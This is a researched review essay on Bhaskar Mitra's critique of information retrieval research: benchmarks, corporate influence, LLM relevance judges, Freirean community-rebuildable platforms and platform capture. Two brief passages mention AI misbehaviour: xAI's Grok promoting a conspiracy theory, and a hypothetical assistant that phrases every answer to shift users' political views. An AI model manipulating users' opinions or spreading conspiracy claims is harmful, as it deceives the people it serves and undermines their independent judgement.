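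Mitra was among about sixty researchers invited to the fourth SWIRL workshop in February 2025. He took part in one of its seven focus groups, which discussed how to centre societal, democratic and emancipatory values in IR. The group urged researchers to identify the values behind their work, debate them openly and find ways to build them into systems. It suggested reviewing the literature to see how the field's values have changed, and adding questions about values to peer review.

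Mitra says that two of his manuscripts, *Search and Society* and *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, informed the discussion. In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, he says that conversations about that manuscript helped to prompt the workshop's call, so the call can't be credited to *Search and Society* alone. The published version of *Search and Society* in turn cites the workshop as a sign that the field is moving. When the organisers asked in advance for important topics, more responses named generative IR, in which AI models write answers, than ethics, fairness and social responsibility (19 compared with nine).

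The clearest institutional change came at the European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) in 2026, where Mitra and Maria Heuss chaired the IR-for-Good track. ECIR's *Call for IR for Good Papers* required anyone proposing a new tool, method, dataset or intervention to include a section on how it would benefit society. Position papers and critiques were exempt. The chairs recommended that authors answer three questions:

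- What need does the work address, and how would it help?
- What has to be true for it to have this effect, and how likely is that in practice?
- What new harms might it cause?

*What is IR-for-Good?* (Heuss and Mitra, 2025) shows how these questions can challenge the familiar claim that a more efficient model helps the environment. When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use it so much more that total consumption rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If a new model needs half the energy per query but people run three times as many queries, energy use rises by half. An author who makes the claim would have to explain why this is unlikely or what would prevent it. Such an explanation would be better than a closing sentence about sustainability, and reviewers can ask for it without sharing Mitra's politics.

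The requirement's effect is less clear. Anand and colleagues, who include Mitra and Heuss, call it a requirement but also say that the chairs "encouraged" authors to comply. They report 56 submissions and 19 acceptances, but not how many authors wrote the section, how good the sections were, or whether a weak one ever led to a rejection. The award for best IR-for-Good paper went to a study measuring political stance in large language models, and an honourable mention went to one on bias in book recommendations at Danish public libraries. ECIR's *IR for Good Paper Session III* included a method for adding fairness constraints to music recommendation. All three subjects would have suited the previous year's track, which ECIR's *Call for “IR for Good” Papers* introduced with concerns such as bias, fairness, privacy and transparency.

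The chairs' theory of change for the track is to try out new practices there and then spread the successful ones to the whole field, so that all IR research serves society. This can work only if other tracks adopt the practices. In 2026, IR-for-Good received about 13% of the 416 full, short, resource, reproducibility and IR-for-Good papers submitted to ECIR. Authors in the other tracks could still leave the social purpose of their work unstated, so the separation between ethics and the rest of IR that Mitra wants to end remains for now.

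The best evidence that researchers other than Mitra can use this idea comes from *A Research Vision for Web Search on Emerging Topics* by Rieger, Dietze and Yu (2025). They study searches on topics about which knowledge is still thin and changing, and use tariffs under the second Trump administration as their example. They cite *Search and Society* for the concept of an imaginary and then state their own, a "healthy and emancipatory information ecosystem" that puts the needs of society and users first. From this they derive three aims for search systems: people should learn effectively, notice that the topic is still changing, and form opinions responsibly.

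Rieger and colleagues' stated vision affects what they propose to measure. Researchers commonly judge automatic summaries by standard performance scores. Rieger and colleagues also want user studies of how summaries affect what people learn, and they warn that a summary of an unsettled topic can give readers a false sense of certainty. Even a summary that is accurate today could fail by that standard. This is the kind of use Mitra hoped for, although their paper is a plan, not a finished study. They expect limited access to commercial platforms to hinder testing and deployment, but they don't explain how a search company might adopt their designs.

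Elsewhere, researchers still often start from the technology. *Report on the Search Futures Workshop at ECIR 2026* (Azzopardi, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) opens with six questions about the future of search, most of them about how to build or trust search based on language models. Mitra helped to organise the first of these workshops in 2024 but is not an author of the 2026 report. In one talk, Leif Azzopardi and Adam Roegiest argued that people increasingly "grow" information with generative AI instead of finding it, and asked whether this would widen access to knowledge or create new privileges. That is a question about society, but they reached it by asking where the technology seems to be heading, whereas Mitra wants researchers to begin by asking what future people want.

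## Who sets the agenda: technology firms, researchers and affected communities

Mitra thinks large technology companies influence which futures researchers consider. In *Search and Society* he mainly asks researchers to resist that influence. By 2026 he also wants communities to be able to take over and rebuild the platforms.

### How companies steer research

Recent advances in AI have depended on large amounts of data and computing power. Mitra, following Meredith Whittaker, points out that a few companies hold much of both. An academic who wants to study how millions of people search, or to train a very large model, usually needs a company's help. Companies also hire researchers and collaborate with universities, which gives them more say over what academics study.

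Technology firms also supply the tests that researchers use to measure progress. Mitra cites MS MARCO and the TREC Deep Learning Track, which he and other industry researchers produced. The organisers worried about acting as "the Pied Piper guiding a significant section of the community". A benchmark can steer research without anyone forbidding other work. If it rewards a model for finding text that answers a web query, a doctoral student who improves the score has a result that reviewers recognise, but one who designs a results page for people to deliberate on has no score to report.

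Mitra argues that leaderboards may lead researchers to focus on winning and lose interest in understanding the problem, and that they favour the groups with the most data and computing power. He prefers what Ellen Voorhees of TREC calls "coopetition", in which groups test competing systems but share the aim of understanding the task. The MS MARCO organisers later moved their leaderboard in this direction.

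When the data, the jobs and the tests all favour the same kind of system, researchers can come to see it as the only way the technology could develop. Mitra calls this technological determinism, and he thinks it protects companies because few people challenge what seems inevitable. He also cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that the dominant values in highly cited AI papers support the concentration of power. Many of those papers had authors at companies or elite universities.

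The organisers' admission supports Mitra's argument about benchmarks. Mitra has less evidence that companies caused researchers to share the corporate vision. Researchers adopted the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, partly because it improved rankings, and many would have done so whoever had invented it. MS MARCO also gave universities training data that they could hardly have collected themselves. Corporate influence is hard to separate from usefulness here, because one dataset can widen access to research while narrowing the range of questions researchers ask.

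### Why language models made this urgent

Mitra gives large language models (LLMs) as a main reason for acting now in both the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper. Conversational search had gone from an ambition to a product in about two years. LLMs were also starting to run searches on people's behalf inside office software, so the search engine was becoming a tool for the model. Mitra thought information retrieval was unusually open to change while these changes were unsettled, and that powerful companies would set its direction if researchers didn't. He warned that without a vision of its own, the field could end up as "just an application of AI".

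LLMs were also taking over one of the field's central tasks, making the relevance judgements that researchers use to train and test ranking models. People have traditionally made these judgements. Paul Thomas and colleagues, including Mitra, reported in 2024 that LLMs such as GPT-4 could predict searchers' preferences better than several groups of human assessors, and Bing was already using the technology. Mitra concluded that these models might be close to the best possible general-purpose judges of relevance.

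Mitra expected researchers to turn to efficiency, evaluation and specialised needs, such as finding a film whose title someone has forgotten. All three were already part of his own work. In their 2026 workshop proposal, Mitra and colleagues list workshops he helped organise on efficient neural ranking and on evaluation with LLMs, as well as shared tasks on "tip of the tongue" searches.

In a 2025 article in the same journal, Ian Soboroff, who helps to run TREC, advised against using LLMs to create the relevance judgements for test collections. If a model's judgements are treated as the truth, a system that finds a relevant document the model missed gets no credit, so the test can't show that a system is better than the judge. Models far stronger than GPT-4 now exist, but using one as the judge would only raise this limit. Mitra, de Rijke and Spina (2026), with other organisers, proposed a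 workshop on further weaknesses of generative systems, including bias and adversarial attacks. An LLM judge would also extend the influence that Mitra describes, because the company that owns it would help to define what counts as a good result.

### The case for working with industry

In 2025 Mitra calls collaboration between academics and companies "critically important", because it grounds research in large real systems and lets the results reach users. LinkedIn's experiment on recruiter search shows the value of such collaboration, since no university could have shown different rankings to hundreds of thousands of recruiters by itself. But Mitra wants academics to resist a single corporate view of what the field is for. He describes the positions of researchers inside companies as "sites for resistance". These researchers are close enough to large systems to notice harms, so he thinks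 they should report them and work on them with academics.

The same paper suggests that the community might consider organising to abolish Big Tech. A researcher could hold both positions by treating collaboration as temporary, but a company has little reason to open its systems to people campaigning to abolish it. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) go further in *Information Access of the Oppressed*. They want research on problems such as bias and privacy to be part of a wider movement whose ultimate aim is abolition.

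### Who chooses a model's values

Developers commonly train language models by having people compare answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Mitra accepts that this prevents some offensive and harmful output, but he objects that alignment research can presuppose universal values. He also objects that a few companies choose the values and that the public has little means of challenging them. The first objection doesn't fit one of the works he cites, a 2020 article by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who starts from moral disagreement and looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite it.

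The complaint about who chooses a model's values holds up better. Mitra and colleagues cite a US executive order of July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory, and a Chinese technical document that requires generative models to respect "core socialist values". They also cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which promoted a conspiracy theory about South Africa that the company's owner, Elon Musk, had helped to popularise. The American order covers only government purchasing, and the timing in the Grok case doesn't prove that Musk gave an instruction. Still, in the first two cases a government openly sets limits on a model's values, and better philosophy about moral disagreement would not prevent that. In his June 2026 article, Mitra no longer mentions universal values when he criticises alignment research, and asks only who has the power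 to choose.

### Freire's "banking" model

Mitra doesn't want ethics specialists to choose society's values either. He takes this argument from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who published *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* in 1968. Freire criticised a "banking" model of education, in which the teacher deposits knowledge and the students memorise and repeat it. In his alternative, problem-posing education, teachers and students examine the students' own situation together and act to change it. Freire thought that nobody could give the oppressed their liberation, because would-be rescuers who treat the oppressed as objects can also manipulate them.

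In 2025 Mitra wrote that a few researchers in his field work on ethics and might expect everyone else to accept their conclusions. He thinks relying on experts may work for improving a ranking model but not for changing society, because the researchers have to change as well.

In 2026 Mitra and colleagues extend the comparison to platforms. Technologists are like the teacher because they decide how a system works, and users are like the students because they can use it but not change it. Technologists who try to reduce bias on users' behalf may mean well, but they leave this relationship unchanged.

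Someone still has to pose the first problem, and Mitra and colleagues ask technologists to do this by presenting the risks of new technology to communities for discussion. They also want critical scholarship to inform these discussions and help people distinguish a structural understanding of oppression from "reactionary narratives". Scholars would therefore keep considerable influence over which views count as emancipatory. Mitra and colleagues limit that influence somewhat by posing problems only about the platform's design and letting communities decide what to make with it.

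### Platforms that communities can change

Mitra and colleagues call their proposal Freirean design, "a design methodology and a political commitment" to involve users in taking over and rebuilding technology. Designers deliberately leave the platform unfinished, or "underdesigned", so that communities can add and replace parts. These might include a ranking component, a moderation service or a way of presenting a subject, such as the history of queer Dalits, who belong to the most oppressed groups in the South Asian caste system. The researchers imagine other groups combining these presentations without asking permission, though the community that made one could withdraw it from a combination.

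For example, a group of wheelchair users could build a guide that ranks local venues by step-free access. A parents' group could combine it with its own guide to places that suit prams. If a property company used the wheelchair users' guide to promote its flats, the wheelchair users could withdraw it from the company's page. On a commercial map service, they could only send feedback and hope someone acted on it.

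Freirean design resembles two older approaches, but gives communities more control:

| Approach | When users can change the design | Who has the final say in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Usually until the designers finish it | Designers, who can reject users' proposals |
| Metadesign | Throughout the system's life | Professionals, who remain responsible for good design |
| Freirean design | Throughout the system's life | Communities, through democratic governance |

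Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1960s and 1970s and was politically committed to giving users a say in decisions that affect them. Mitra and colleagues argue that technologists still tend to set the terms. They quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "participate" but ends with "they profit".

Metadesign comes closer, and Mitra and colleagues borrow the idea of underdesign from it. But Gerhard Fischer, one of its advocates, writes that normal users don't generally build tools as good as a professional's. In reply, Mitra and colleagues define users by their lack of power instead of their lack of skill. In their definition, a user is someone who needs another person's approval to change the system. This draws attention to real barriers, such as closed code and lack of money, but it doesn't fully answer Fischer, because a community could have permission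 and money and still build a poor search engine.

Mitra and colleagues pose eight problems, four about running the platform and four about protecting it from hostile governments and companies, but present no prototype. Some of the solutions would conflict. A platform must be able to remove child sexual abuse material quickly, but they recognise that the same tools could be used for censorship. They also want a platform that states cannot pressure into acting through regulation or orders. Such a platform could resist a dictator, but also a settlement like the one that made Meta correct discriminatory housing adverts. They say the platform should respect the law "where possible", which leaves its own governing body to decide when to disobey it.

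Mitra and colleagues admit that involving many communities could slow development. They hope it won't, because groups would work independently instead of through a central team, much as in Eric Raymond's account of open-source software, but they call this speculation. The platform could also be hard to use. When people left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022, many felt poorly equipped to choose a server, and a platform that invites people to rebuild it could demand much more of them. Open-source projects also depend on contributors with skills and spare time, which many marginalised people lack. Mitra and colleagues suggest considering ways to pay community members, but the money would have to come from funders who couldn't use it to control the platform.

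### From corporate influence to platform capture

Freirean design is meant to guard against platform capture, in which a state, company or wealthy individual takes control of an information access platform for its own ends. Mitra gives this danger less attention in *Search and Society*, concentrating on how companies influence research. A researcher can resist corporate influence by choosing another topic, but that won't stop an owner from changing how a platform ranks the news.

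In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (December 2025), Mitra defines the field as research on information access that challenges all forms of human oppression as part of wider collective action. He adapts a sequence of tasks from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: diagnose what is wrong, imagine workable alternatives and explain how to get there. The first project he lists is protection against capture. He wants platforms that no regime or privileged individual can easily take over and that governments can't block during protests. Other projects include ranking well without records of user behaviour and resisting manipulation. As a future risk, he describes a digital assistant that phrases every answer in the form most likely to change the user's political opinions.

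Mitra thinks decentralised search may be an essential defence, but not a sufficient one. Citing Hendrix and Flowers (2022), he argues that decentralised technology doesn't by itself make online spaces safe for marginalised people, because the society around it is still racist, sexist and unequal in other ways. If each operator sets its own rules, for example, a Black user who reports harassment depends on whether that operator takes racism seriously. Mitra therefore also wants new forms of governance that give marginalised people a say in ownership and moderation, but he doesn't specify how these would work.

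Mitra and colleagues also criticise the search project OpenWebSearch.eu for aiming at Europe's digital sovereignty. They argue that the project would reduce the power of American companies but wouldn't represent the global south, where 85% of the world's people live. They nevertheless expect it to attract far more funding than their own project and to develop technology they could use.

The word "capture" appears in the subtitle of *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*, a workshop that Mitra and four colleagues proposed for the SIGIR conference in July 2026. They planned a day of talks and group discussions, ending with an hour to draft a manifesto for the research community. It is unclear whether participants completed one. For a second JEDI workshop, scheduled for 6 November 2026, Mitra and colleagues again promised a "co-created research manifesto", with an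 hour to write it. They planned it for the annual meeting of the Association for Information Science and Technology, the society to which Belkin and Robertson had presented their warning fifty years earlier.

The workshop in the SIGIR proposal is open to anyone who supports its aims, but its target audience is researchers and practitioners. The proposal doesn't explain how members of affected communities who don't attend academic conferences would take part. The organisers also say they will ask people to leave if they want to debate whether a group deserves justice. This rule is sensible for a group with one day to write a manifesto, but the result would mostly express the views of sympathetic academics. By Freire's standard, they would still need to develop it with the people it concerns.

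### Leaving the industry

Mitra announced that he was leaving the industry four months after the journal published his description of industry positions as sites for resistance. In *Why I am leaving big tech…*, Mitra (2025) writes that he learned in June that he was being laid off, after almost two decades in large technology companies. He then decided not to look for another job at such a company or at a typical Silicon Valley start-up. His reasons include the hype around AI and the industry's support for Israel's war in Gaza, which he calls a genocide. In June 2026, he writes that he "decided to leave in objection to their harmful impact on society". This later account leaves out the layoff, but the two are compatible if he means that he decided not to go back.

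Another reason Mitra gives is that companies were rapidly narrowing what their researchers could criticise, which bears directly on the idea of resistance from within. He says researchers could discuss fairness and representational harms if this made the company look responsible, but couldn't criticise the company's power or anything that brought in profit. This is one insider's account, and *Search and Society* complicates it, because the paper suggests abolishing Big Tech and lists Mitra's Microsoft affiliation on its first page. A company researcher could evidently publish such criticism in March 2025, though there is no evidence that it changed what the company did.

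Mitra has had more success within a professional body. In *ACM and Caste* (2026), he describes finding that the anti-harassment policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, SIGIR's parent organisation, didn't mention caste. He contacted Vanessa Murdock, then SIGIR's chair, who raised the matter, and by April 2026 the association had added caste to the policy. This change didn't threaten anyone's revenue, whereas many of the changes he wants from search companies would.

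Mitra's 2026 papers list him as an independent researcher in Montréal, although Drexel University's catalogue entry for the JEDI proposal gives his affiliation as Keio University. As an independent researcher, he no longer has an employer to limit his criticism, but he has also lost access to the search logs and live systems he wanted industry researchers to use.
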